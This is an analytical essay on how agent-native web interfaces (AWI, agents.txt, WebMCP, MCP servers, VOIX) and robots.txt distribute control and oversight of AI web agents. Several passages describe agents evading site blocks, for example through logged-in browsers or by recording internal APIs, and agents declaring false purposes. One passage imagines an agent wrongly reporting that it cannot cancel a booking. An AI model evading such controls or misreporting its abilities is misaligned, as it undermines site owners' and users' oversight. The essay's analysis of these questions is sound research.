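# How a web redesigned for AI agents would change who oversees and controls them

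## How AI agents use websites now, and what a redesign would change

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites for a person or an organisation. Booking a flight by hand means searching several travel sites, adjusting filters, comparing tabs and paying. With a web agent, the traveller asks for a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and the agent searches, compares options and books. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the "agentic web", an internet where agents plan and carry out tasks for their users, and where websites and services are accessible to agents.

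AI agents still use websites largely through pages designed for people. Researchers, browser makers and network companies are now proposing, and in some cases building, agent-native interfaces, which give agents a separate way to use a website. The usual argument for these interfaces is efficiency, but whoever designs one also decides which actions an agent may take on a site, how it must identify itself and what record is kept of its activity.

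### How a web agent reads and uses a page

A web agent runs in a loop. It receives a description of the page, picks an action, and then receives a description of the resulting page. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent as a policy π, a rule that determines the action aₜ at step t from the user's instruction i, the current observation oₜ, and the history of earlier actions and observations. Its sample instruction is to find all white shoes in size 10 and add them to a wishlist. The agent can click an element, type text, go to an address or switch tabs, roughly as a person at a keyboard would. An automation program such as Playwright performs the chosen action in a browser and returns the new state.

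*Build agent-friendly websites*, Kulikowski and More's guide on Google's site for web developers, describes three forms the observation can take. A screenshot shows layout, colour and size, so an agent is likely to treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link. The page's code, which the browser holds as a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model), shows how elements are related, for instance that a Buy Now button belongs to a particular product. The accessibility tree, a summary that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids, lists the name, role and state of each button, slider and input field.

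Each form leaves out information. A screenshot doesn't show the contents of a collapsed menu, and the code may show only a generic box where a developer has used styling and scripts to make a button. Current agents therefore combine the forms and check one against another, but details that no human visitor would notice can still cause errors. Kulikowski and More warn site owners about transparent overlays, clickable elements smaller than 8 square pixels, and an Add to Cart button whose position changes between product categories. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, explain that to add one item to a to-do list, an agent has to parse the code, guess which button means "Add" and simulate a click, which may fail if the page has changed since the agent last read it.

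Reading the DOM tree can also be expensive. Lù and colleagues point out that it can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process and their makers charge for. At the $2 per million input tokens they assume for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a task with twenty steps of a million tokens each would cost about $40. That figure uses a 2025 price and a very large page, so it isn't typical. Researchers have found ways to prune the page first, but methods that work on one website tend not to work on others. Cheaper tokens lower the cost, but the agent still processes the same irrelevant markup at every step.

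Some agents call a site's API instead of using its pages when they can. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another on terms its owner sets. Lù and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because APIs usually offer far fewer actions than the page does and their owners cut off heavy users. It can also be unsafe, since an agent that uses a powerful key to access a site's internal API directly can skip the password prompts and two-factor checks that a person would meet. Such steps are part of what protects websites today, so a redesign that removes them has to provide other safeguards.

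### Two designs, and who sets the limits in each

Lù and colleagues propose an agentic web interface, or AWI. They deliberately offer six principles for it and no prototype. The interface should be standardised, with a working group of experts defining its structure and the actions it supports. It should be human-centric, which means, among other things, that a person can pause the agent midway and change the task. It should be safe against malicious agents, malicious content and failures partway through a task. Its representations should be optimal, giving the agent only what the task requires. It should be efficient to host, since agents will add traffic, and developer-friendly, since each site's own staff will have to build and maintain it.

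The more concrete suggestions would give websites and users specific controls over agents. Each site would keep access control lists for agents, limiting what they can read and do. For example, an agent might use a credit card stored in a password manager without receiving the number. Before a destructive action, such as deleting an account, the agent would need the user's explicit confirmation. To tell the user from the agent, the site could ask for a passkey or a fingerprint instead of a CAPTCHA. A task queue would limit how many agents use the site at once, so that human visitors notice no slowdown.

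At present, an agent working in a logged-in browser can attempt almost anything its user could do there. Under an AWI, the site would decide which actions the agent could take. Lù and colleagues expect that this may be more than an API allows but less than a human visitor can do. The user would still set permission levels and approve dangerous steps. But because the agent would ask the user for permission, this safeguard would depend on the company that supplies the agent as well as on the site.

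*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) starts from an "agent-as-human-proxy" principle, which gives an agent the same presumption of access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". An agent could read any page open to the public. It could also use its user's paid subscriptions through a delegation token, a credential that the user derives from an existing login and can revoke. Headers on each request would identify the agent, the kind of user it represents and the purpose of the request. The site would publish its terms in agents.txt, a more detailed successor to robots.txt, the file in which sites now tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. In the paper's sample file, personal agents may read 100,000 tokens a day for free, subscribers' agents have no limit, and crawlers collecting training data need a licence. Sites would slow agents down by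 default and block only malicious behaviour.

These rules on access belong to a set of ten principles that also cover payment and content. For example, publishers set their own prices, and every page includes a declaration of where its content came from and how far a human supervised it. Sites would serve agents a stripped-down text format alongside the human page. Bandara and colleagues cite tests in which this kind of delivery used 67.6% fewer tokens than ordinary HTML.

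Both designs ration agents' access rather than exclude them, but they differ over who sets the limits. A shop that lets customers cancel orders but doesn't let their agents do so would be using an AWI normally, but under the proxy principle it would need a reason. Bandara and colleagues write mainly about reading and paying for content, where it is easiest to defend the presumption that agents may do what their users can. Lù and colleagues pay more attention to actions that a user may regret.

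The Agent-First proposal has its own weakness, which is that it relies on agents to declare their purpose truthfully. Bandara and colleagues maintain that agents.txt is no honour system, because a server can automatically apply the right rule to the declared purpose. They propose cryptographic signatures to make impersonation harder, but concede that an operator with a valid key can sign a false statement of intent. Their longer-term remedy is to monitor agents for behaviour that does not fit the declared use, which would require monitoring on a scale that does not exist and would raise privacy problems. Few companies see enough of the web to run such a system.

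### Who can see an action, and who can stop it

Several control points lie between an instruction and its effect. At each one, some party can allow, refuse, limit or record what the agent does. Oversight means seeing and reviewing an action, while control means permitting or stopping it. The table shows both for an ordinary task, such as an agent buying a pair of shoes.

| Party | What it can permit or stop | What it can see |
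|---|---|---|
| User | The task itself, the logins and money the agent may use | The result, and whatever the agent reports |
| Agent vendor | Tasks the agent will refuse, services it may reach | For an agent on its own servers: instructions, pages and actions |
| Browser maker | What software inside the browser may read, click or block | Activity in the browser, if the browser reports it |
| Network intermediary | Whether a request reaches the site | Requests to all the sites it serves |
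| Website | Pages, actions and accounts | Requests and account activity, often without knowing whether a person or an agent is behind them |
| Standards body | Which actions, identities and permissions a common format can express | No individual actions |
| Court or regulator | Which refusals, and which ways round them, are lawful | Records that it obtains, usually after the event |

A network intermediary is a company whose servers stand between visitors and websites and can filter the traffic. Cloudflare is the most important one here. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare post from mid-2026, that more than 20% of the web is behind the company's network. When agents make purchases, payment companies are also involved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card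 issuer each recognise that an agent made the purchase, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

A party often has only one of the two powers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how websites receive requests from an agent's intermediary and lose sight of the user behind it. A site can therefore refuse a request without knowing whose it was. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, object to platforms that secretly block or degrade agents, which leaves users unable to tell why a task failed. A user may also be able to see what an agent did but not stop it, as when a full and accurate report of a purchase arrives an hour after it went through.

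At any control point, we can ask who can refuse an action, who can see it, and how easily others can get around the refusal or switch to another provider. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, has agents that check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems without any list of approved counterparties. A website can refuse such an agent if it detects it. The user can follow what the agent does, but to the site the agent may look like a customer. Getting around a refusal is often easy because the agent can use a browser in which the user has already logged in, and Pattison and colleagues report that workarounds soon follow each new defence. Websites therefore have only crude control, which agents can often evade, and outsiders have very little oversight.

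### What the traffic figures measure

Most public knowledge about agent traffic comes from companies that sell ways of managing it. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published at the end of September, automated visitors make up more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part. In the same announcement, Cloudflare offered site owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. In November it added controls aimed at personal agents, described in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). Cloudflare's commercial interest does not make its figure wrong, and The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* cites two other firms, Thales and HUMAN Security, that also find that more than half of traffic is automated, although they too sell defences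 against bots.

The bigger difficulty is that the figures for automated traffic include more than agents. In June 2026, 57.4% of the traffic in Cloudflare's data was automated, and SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed all of it to agents. That share also includes search crawlers, scrapers and programs collecting text to train models. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, Weiss and colleagues found that training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* adds that the measure covers only requests for HTML pages, not video, email or mobile apps, and that AI bots averaged 4.2% of those requests in 2025. The Next Web reports that traffic from agents that click, fill in forms and make purchases grew by nearly 8,000% in a year,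 but their share of traffic can't be worked out from a growth rate without a starting level.

Counts of AI traffic can be too low or too high. Detection systems catch traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern, as Fortune (2026) notes, so agents in browsers that imitate people go uncounted. Traffic labeled as AI can also be something else. In *Cloudflare*, a column for the trade site Search Engine Journal, Manic (2026) found that the largest supposed AI crawler on the columnist's own site was a program searching for login credentials under a nonprofit's name. None of these figures isolates agents acting for individual users, the group for which a redesign would matter most.

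### Fewer hands or more

The case for expecting control over agents to become concentrated draws on earlier software that promised to act for its users. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compare ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. Collaborative projects once kept spam blocklists whose criteria people debated in public. As spam became an industry, good filtering came to need data on user behaviour that only large email providers held. Inboxes got cleaner, but the organised ability to dispute what counts as spam collapsed. Gamba and colleagues see similar conditions forming around agents. Most agents run on their providers' servers and can call only the services those providers permit, and one protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), became the common way for agents to reach outside tools within about a year. *The Next Paradigm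 Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that the company that ships an agent influences, through defaults, which services it can find, so one gatekeeper may simply replace another. Bandara and colleagues, who want the redesign, accept that infrastructure providers benefit from being its chokepoint. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Gamba and colleagues leave open whether better spam filtering required giving up public challenge.

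The case for dispersion starts with agents that can work across services without the platforms' agreement. Pattison and colleagues argue that such agents make services interoperable from the user's side. An agent can compare terms, ignore a platform's defaults and do much of the work of switching services, all of which weakens lock-in, the cost of leaving a service once one's data or habits depend on it. Some of the tools are already public. OpenClaw is open source, and Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can run their own MCP client and servers. But Pattison and colleagues also find that existing laws and terms of service give platforms "practically unlimited discretion" to block agents. They call for a presumption that users may delegate their access, disclosure by both platforms and agents, and restrictions only in proportion to concrete risks. Without some such change, the dispersion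 they describe depends on agents evading blocks or platforms choosing to let them in.

A site's control over agents therefore depends largely on whether a user whose agent is refused has another way in. When Google restricted what extensions could do in Chrome, the volunteers' ad-blocking lists survived, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Firefox kept the older interface, so the blocker uBlock Origin kept all its functions there. For web agents, the nearest equivalent to Firefox is the ordinary web page. While agents can still fall back on it, a site that offers them only a few actions has limited control over them. If sites close the page to agents once the new interface exists, agents will be able to do only what each site's published list of actions allows.

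## Tools published by websites: who decides what an agent can do

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a refundable double room in Lisbon for two nights in March, for no more than €300 in total. The agent might click through the hotel's ordinary page, call functions that the page offers in the browser, or send a request to a separate server that the hotel runs for agents. The room and the price may be the same each time, but these methods differ in who decides which options the agent has and who has a chance to stop the booking before it goes through.

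### Booking on the ordinary page

On the ordinary page, the agent works from screenshots, the page's code and the accessibility tree. It enters the dates, looks for a free-cancellation filter, opens a rate and searches for the cancellation terms, which may sit behind a link. Then it fills in the guest's details and clicks the button to confirm the booking. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) found that agents shopping through ordinary pages needed an average of 23 steps per task.

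The agent acts in the browser's open session. If the traveller has logged in, the hotel charges their saved card and the booking appears in their account. The traveller can interrupt if they are watching, and the agent vendor can make the agent ask before it pays. The hotel can refuse only if it notices the agent. The agent could also cancel the booking an hour later, or open a rival's site in another tab and compare prices.

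### Booking through WebMCP

WebMCP is a draft browser interface, not yet a standard, that lets an open web page offer tools to an agent. A tool is a named function with a description and a fixed input format. According to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, Chrome and Edge were running public trials in November 2026, and ChatGPT's desktop app already supported the interface. The hotel might publish the tool below, which is modeled on a flight-booking example in *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), on Google's documentation site for Chrome.

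```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "book_room",
  description: "Book a room at this hotel and charge the guest's saved card.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      rateId: { type: "string", description: "A rate found with search_rooms" },
      checkIn: { type: "string", format: "date" },
      checkOut: { type: "string", format: "date" },
      refundableOnly: { type: "boolean" },
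      maxTotal: { type: "number", description: "Limit in euros, with taxes" }
    },
    required: ["rateId", "checkIn", "checkOut"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (input) => {
    return await bookRoom(input);  // the hotel's own code
  }
});
```

The hotel's script registers the tool when the page loads, by passing it to `document.modelContext` (`navigator.modelContext` in earlier drafts). The description explains the tool to the agent's language model in ordinary words. The input schema lists the values the agent can send and their types, and `execute` holds the code that makes the booking. In the April 2026 draft of *WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, the browser rejects a tool if another on the page has the same name, the description is empty, or the schema can't be converted to text, but no step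 checks whether the description matches what the code does.

An agent connected to the page then asks the browser for the current list of tools. The browser supplies them along with the page's address, title and permission scope, as Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents* explains. The agent doesn't have to look at the page's layout at all. Its model chooses a tool and writes a short call:

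```json
{
  "tool": "book_room",
  "arguments": {
    "rateId": "double-flex",
    "checkIn": "2027-03-12",
    "checkOut": "2027-03-14",
    "refundableOnly": true,
    "maxTotal": 300
  }
}
```

The browser passes these values to the hotel's function and runs it inside the open page, using the traveller's session. The function returns a result, such as a confirmation number, and the agent continues its task. MCP Playground Online notes that the hotel needs no separate server address or login procedure for agents, because the code runs where the traveller has already logged in.

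The traveller's two conditions fit into this call only because the hotel included `refundableOnly` and `maxTotal` in the schema. If it had left out `refundableOnly`, the agent would have to work out from the search results which rates were refundable, assuming those results included the terms. The schema also controls only the form of the input, so it can require `maxTotal` to be a number but can't make `bookRoom` compare that number with the price.

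The hotel can stop a booking by leaving the tool out, removing it when the page changes, rejecting the call in its own code, or switching WebMCP off for the whole page with a single header. The traveller or the agent can cancel a call that is still running, and the browser then sends a cancellation signal to the hotel's function. Klepper and Beaufort advise developers to pass that signal on to slow operations such as network requests. If the hotel's developers haven't done so, or the request has already reached the hotel's server, the booking may still go through.

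### Booking through a remote MCP server

WebMCP borrows the form of its tools from MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, but MCP doesn't need a web page. The hotel would run an MCP server at its own address. The agent's application would connect to it and request the list of tools, each with a name, description and input schema. It would then send `book_room` with its arguments over the internet, and the hotel's server would make the booking and return a result.

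The agent has no browser session to use, so the traveller normally has to connect their hotel account to the agent's application beforehand. They log in once and grant the application a token, which the hotel can later revoke. Copes notes in *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents* that someone has to know an MCP integration exists and set it up, while a WebMCP agent finds the tools when it arrives on the page. Skipping the setup saves effort, but it also removes the point when a person would normally check what they are connecting to.

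| | Ordinary page | WebMCP | Remote MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Text, buttons, forms and images | The page's tools, and the page itself if the agent looks | The server's tools and their results |
| Who carries out the booking | The agent, by clicking and typing | The hotel's code in the traveller's browser | The hotel's server |
| Whose login | The traveller's open session | The traveller's open session | The traveller's account, through a token |
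| Who can stop it | Traveller, agent vendor, browser maker; the hotel if it detects the agent | The same parties, and the hotel through its choice of tools | Traveller, agent vendor and hotel; no browser maker |

The agent vendor gains most from the move to remote servers, because it can then steer customers away from the hotel by leaving it out of the application's directory. If the hotel's tools were on its own page, the vendor would have to make the agent refuse a site that the traveller can see in their own browser.

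### Which safeguards bind anyone

A site can attach hints to its tools. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that only reads information, such as a room search. According to InfoQ (2026), it helps an agent decide when it can safely skip asking a person to confirm. `untrustedContentHint` marks output that comes from someone other than the site, such as guest reviews, so that the agent treats it more cautiously. `consequentialHint` marks bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, and lets the agent or browser ask the user first. Each hint is false unless the site's developer sets it to true.

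No agent has to obey these hints. The April draft defined only `readOnlyHint` and described it as optional metadata. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent makers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise. That is sensible advice, but it fails if a hotel marks its booking tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose. agent-browser, software that lets AI agents operate a browser, is stricter and doesn't let a page's hints override its own rules on confirmation. Its documentation also warns that filtering by domain won't prevent a page from misrepresenting what a tool does.

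The draft also includes a way for the site itself to ask the user for confirmation. In the middle of a booking, the hotel's code could call `requestUserInteraction()` to have the traveller confirm the price. The April draft named this function and described its purpose, but in place of the browser's instructions it had only a note reading "TODO: fill this out". In June the group, which is hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, decided to replace the function. The minutes, the W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), record a plan for a function called `requestUserInput()`. In September, Chrome for Developers (2026) was still referring site owners to the old function.

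The replacement has three proposed modes, and the group agreed to specify only the "interactive" mode at first, in which the traveller answers on the hotel's page. In "form" mode, the agent's application would show a form and return the answers to the tool. In "url" mode, the traveller would open a separate address, which suits an agent that runs a browser on a remote server and communicates with its user through a phone. The choice of mode would affect who sees a card number. Brandon Walderman of Microsoft pointed out at the meeting that in form mode the agent's software could read what the user typed, even if its language model never received it. In url mode, the sensitive details would bypass the agent.

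MCP has a comparable mechanism. Under its July 2026 specification, a server can answer a tool call with a request for more input, such as a confirmation. The agent's application then collects the answer and sends the original call again. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* notes that the protocol doesn't itself ensure that repeating a call has the same effect as making it once. The hotel would therefore have to avoid booking two rooms for a traveller who confirmed once.

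All these requests start in the hotel's own code, so the hotel decides whether to ask. A confirmation that protects the traveller from a careless or dishonest hotel has to come from the agent or the browser. In the W3C Technical Architecture Group's review of WebMCP, recorded in *Incubation* (2026), Sarah Drasner argued for the proposal but acknowledged that a safeguard such as the read-only hint still relies on the agent to act on it properly. Marcos Cáceres, one of the reviewers, said in September that the permission layer was still missing.

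### What agents gain from tools

Companies are testing WebMCP despite these gaps because agents usually work faster and more cheaply with tools. In the most careful comparison, Steiner and colleagues at the University of Mannheim built four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents the same 91 tasks through four interfaces. One agent used the ordinary HTML pages. Another used a search index of pages collected in advance (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A third called each shop's own tools over MCP. The fourth used NLWeb, which builds on MCP but lets an agent send each shop a question in plain language and get the answer in a shared format.

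The table averages the results over four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A task counted as complete only if the agent's answer was exactly right. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, gives partial credit and falls when an agent misses correct products or includes wrong ones.

| Interface | Tasks completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
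| HTML pages | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

MCP roughly halved the cost and cut the time by almost four-fifths, but it raised the completion rate by only five percentage points. Some of that improvement may come from better search rather than from the tools themselves. The HTML agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box, while the MCP servers searched by meaning, with the same technique as the RAG index. RAG also did slightly better than both tool-based interfaces, although it didn't use the shops' tools to search for products. An agent can therefore read a site efficiently without the site deciding what it can ask. But for carts and checkout, the RAG agent had to call functions that the researchers had written for it.

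For cart and checkout tasks, whether MCP helped depended on the model. GPT-4.1 completed all of them on ordinary pages but only 73% over MCP. GPT-5 completed 67% on ordinary pages and 93% over MCP, and the other two models also did better over MCP. There were only 15 of these tasks, so one failure changes a score by nearly seven percentage points. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may find ordinary pages easier.

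Tools didn't prevent mistakes of judgement either. Steiner and colleagues examined the errors of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and counted 330 wrongly included products with MCP and 96 with RAG. Many failed the task's requirements or were the wrong variant. An agent with a tidy list of hotel rates could similarly pick a non-refundable one when the user asked for a refundable one.

More recent results are better for WebMCP. In nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), agents tried 49 tasks three times each, across eight sites. They succeeded in 97% of attempts with WebMCP, compared with 84% to 94% with methods based on screenshots or page structure, and WebMCP was 3 to 11 times cheaper. Nekuda isn't neutral, since its own Idan Levin cited these results while arguing for WebMCP in the W3C review. The benchmark also measures sites that already have suitable tools, which most sites don't.

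*The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports less favourable results for three agent systems on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites. With tools, the agents generally used more tokens, and only one system needed fewer steps. That system, WALT, had just a few fairly simple tools per website. The system with a very large library of API tools became less efficient because its agent had to search through them all. Language models wrote some of the tools, and those were often of little use, so the findings don't transfer directly to tools that a hotel writes for its own page. Still, they suggest that a hotel would serve agents better with a few good tools than with many, although a shorter list would leave out more of what the site can do.

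### VOIX and the claim that developers gain control

Sven Schultze, Nils Schoenfeld and others at the Technical University of Darmstadt built VOIX in 2025, with the question of control central to its design. VOIX, described in their paper *Building the Web for Agents* (2025), adds two elements to HTML. A `<tool>` tag declares an action and its parameters, and a `<context>` tag gives the agent the current state of the page. A hotel could declare `book_room` in a `<tool>` tag and put the selected dates in a `<context>` tag.

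Three parties divide the work. The website declares the tools and runs the code behind them. A browser agent, in this case a Chrome extension, collects the declarations and triggers the actions. The inference provider, whoever runs the language model, chooses which tool to call. The traveller could use a commercial provider or run a model on their own computer.

Sixteen developers in six teams tested VOIX at a three-day hackathon, and every team finished a working application. Their average rating on a standard usability questionnaire was 72.34 out of 100, a little above the usual average of 68. Schultze and colleagues also timed eleven tasks on three of the applications, and VOIX finished ten of them in under three seconds. Perplexity's Comet browser took between 4 and 230 seconds and failed once. An agent running GPT-5 mini in the BrowserGym test environment took between 4 seconds and 21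 minutes and failed twice. VOIX had an advantage because the teams had already built tools that suited these commands. For example, the right tool can create a week's training plan, the longest task, in one call instead of a very long series of clicks.

Schultze and colleagues claim that VOIX shifts control to the website's developer while protecting the user's privacy. They are right that the website never receives the user's conversation with the agent, and that the user can switch off particular pieces of context. But the site receives the arguments of each call, and its developers decide which arguments to request. A hotel whose tool has a `maxTotal` field learns how much the traveller is willing to pay. A careful agent would leave that field empty and compare the prices itself, but only if the hotel had made the field optional.

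The claim about control is harder to support. The study tested whether developers could learn VOIX, but included no agent that tried to act outside the declared tools. The Chrome extension passes only the declared tools and context to the model because its makers wrote it that way. It places a script in the page, and another vendor's extension could use such a script to read everything else there. So VOIX gives a developer control only over agents whose vendors agree to respect the tags.

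### When a list of tools limits the agent

WebMCP has the same limitation. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* presents the interface as an addition to a page that works without it. If the hotel offers `book_room` but not `cancel_booking`, an agent with access to the page can still find and click the cancellation link.

Agents can also make tools that the site never offered. In 2026, researchers at Microsoft described an agent that operates the browser by writing short programs, which it can package as reusable commands. After working out how to cancel one booking, such an agent could save the steps and run them again with a different booking number. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that records the internal addresses through which a website's pages fetch data. It had collected about 10,000 of these addresses across more than 500 domains by observing ordinary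 use. Agents can then send requests to the addresses directly. A site can change the addresses or block the requests, but it can't prevent them just by leaving a tool off its list.

To limit agents to the tools on its list, the hotel would have to keep them off its ordinary page, but WebMCP doesn't help it detect agents. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of WebMCP's main developers, told the W3C reviewers that the interface can't verify whether a human is controlling the browser.

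The company behind an agent can limit it to a site's published tools more easily than the site can. Farolino gave the example of Apple's Siri, which operates Mac applications only through App Intents, the functions that app developers declare for it, even though those applications have buttons that software could press. If a browser maker or agent vendor adopted the same rule for websites, its agents could use only the tools each site lists, and sites would not have to detect them. Users might find such an agent safer and more predictable, though less capable.

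Even without a rule, efforts to save tokens may produce a similar result. Steiner and colleagues recommend that agents prefer an index or tools where these exist, with ordinary pages as a possible fallback. An agent tuned to use fewer tokens might read the hotel's tools, find none for cancelling, and report that it can't cancel the booking. The traveller wouldn't know that a link on the page would have worked.

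### What a site can leave out

A hotel has commercial reasons to leave some functions out of the tools it publishes. It will probably offer search and payment because it wants bookings, but it may leave out cancellation, which costs it money, and price comparison, which may lose it customers. Its search tool could also favour the rates it wants to sell, omitting refundable ones or listing them last. Hotels can already do much of this on ordinary pages, where they decide how prominent to make the cancellation link. But an agent limited to the hotel's tools can't look elsewhere for a missing function, as a person can search a page for a hidden link.

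Many omissions will be innocent. The teams at the VOIX hackathon found the tags easy to use but argued over which tools were worth making, and sometimes settled for basic ones. Schultze and colleagues expect that tools will stop matching the visible page as developers add features to one and forget the other. They also warn that tools built around a whole goal fail when the user wants something the developer didn't foresee. An outdated tool can be worse than a missing one. InfoQ describes a refund tool that still works after its refund policy is out of date, so the agent takes the wrong action without triggering an error. Our traveller could end up with a room that the tool described as refundable under terms the hotel had already withdrawn.

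A single platform can decide what agents are able to do on many sites at once. In the W3C review, Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts, listed tools for searching the catalogue, managing orders, showing product variants and looking up store policies, among others. These cover much of what a shopper would want, but a function missing from the list could be missing from all of those storefronts.

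Sites can make price comparison harder without blocking it. In the Mannheim shops, each MCP server had its own functions and result format, while the NLWeb agent received results from every shop in the same format. The two agents were about equally accurate, but the MCP agent used nearly twice as many tokens and cost almost three times as much per task. A traveller would notice that difference more when comparing thirty hotels than when comparing two.

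Outsiders will find omissions hard to spot. According to Google's documentation, tools run visibly on the page, which helps the user follow a booking. But this visibility doesn't extend to which tools exist or what data they returned. In October 2026 the Technical Architecture Group, which hadn't yet reached a final position, was concerned that users might not know which tools are available without asking the agent. Some of its members want the W3C to finish the declarative version of WebMCP first. In that version, the developer adds labels to an ordinary HTML form to turn it into a tool, so the agent gets a form that people can also see and use.

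Developers have so far preferred to write tools in code. In August, Farolino reported about 172 million registrations of these tools in Chrome's trial, compared with roughly 20,000 of declarative tools. A page can register its tools again each time it loads, so these figures don't show how many sites were involved. Farolino argues that forms can't express much of what web applications do, such as filtering results or editing a picture. But booking or cancelling a hotel room is mostly a matter of filling in a form.

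The Technical Architecture Group also fears that people will eventually be unable to use some sites in the normal way. At present, a traveller whose agent has no tool for cancelling can log in and cancel by hand. If the hotel moved its bookings to an interface that only agents could use, the traveller would depend on the hotel's list of tools as much as the agent does.

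## robots.txt and the limits of voluntary rules

A hotel that wanted to keep agents off its ordinary pages could start with its robots.txt file. The convention dates from 1994, and search engines adopted it although nobody could force them to. It is the web's longest-running example of sites writing rules and relying on visitors' software to follow them.

### A convention among robot authors

In 1993 and 1994, programs then known as robots moved from page to page by following links. Some swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others got stuck in endless generated pages or triggered scripts with effects such as casting a vote. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) recounts that Martijn Koster, after crawlers overwhelmed his own site, proposed that site owners publish their wishes in a text file.

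Robot developers agreed on the format among themselves, on a mailing list, on 30 June 1994. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes it as a common facility that most robot authors offered to the web, and adds that it was "not enforced by anybody". Three days after the agreement, Koster (1994) wrote in *ANNOUNCE* that most operating robots already used the file or had promised to support it soon. Supporting it took little effort, because any server could host a text file and a robot could learn a site's whole policy with one request.

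According to Google, search engines adopted robots.txt to help site owners manage their server resources. They probably had a commercial reason too. A search engine needs pages to index, and most sites want the visitors it sends, so neither had much to gain from conflict. An early survey of more than 7,500 websites, summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026), fits this explanation. The sites' robots.txt files more often let in popular search crawlers, such as Google's and Yahoo's, and favoured them roughly in line with their market share. This shows that sites wanted the big engines to crawl them, but not that the engines obeyed robots.txt for that reason.

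For 25 years the convention had no official text, and developers interpreted it in slightly different ways. Koster and three Google employees then wrote one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2022 as *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues). It sets out exactly how a crawler should interpret each line. Its introduction states that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." A site that needs to control access should use a real security measure such as a login. Koster and colleagues also warn that listing a private path in the file tells everyone where it is.

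### How a client reads the file

The hotel from the previous section might publish this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /book/
Allow: /book/rates

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /book/
```

A client that follows the standard downloads the file from the top level of the site and looks for its own name, ignoring capital letters. GPTBot, which collects text for training OpenAI's models, finds a group that bars it from every page. A crawler that the file doesn't name uses the group marked with an asterisk. It compares the address of the page with each path in that group and follows the rule with the longest match. It may fetch `/book/rates`, because the Allow line matches eleven characters and `Disallow: /book/` matches only six. If no line matches, it may fetch the page.

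ChatGPT-User and Claude-User fetch pages when someone asks ChatGPT or Claude a question. The hotel's robots.txt gives them their own group of rules, and a client that finds its own group ignores the group marked with an asterisk. So these two are allowed to fetch `/account/`, which is an easy mistake to make and probably not what the hotel intended. They are also not allowed to fetch `/book/rates`, which is open to crawlers the file doesn't name.

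The standard also covers failures. If the server reports that the file doesn't exist, the client may fetch anything, but if the server is broken, the client must assume everything is off limits. A client may keep a copy of the file, normally for no more than 24 hours.

The client does all of this itself. The hotel's server sends everyone the same text and gets no report of whether a client made the comparison. The format also covers only names and paths, so the hotel can't use it to let agents prepare a booking on condition that the traveller confirms it, as it could try to do with a WebMCP tool.

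### Who followed the rules in 2025

Sites came to rely on the file much more once AI companies began collecting text. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked archived copies of it for thousands of news sites with a good record for accuracy. In September 2023, 23% of the sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, and by May 2025 nearly 60% did. The practice is rarer across the web as a whole, at about 13% of 668,523 sites in a September 2026 sample, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

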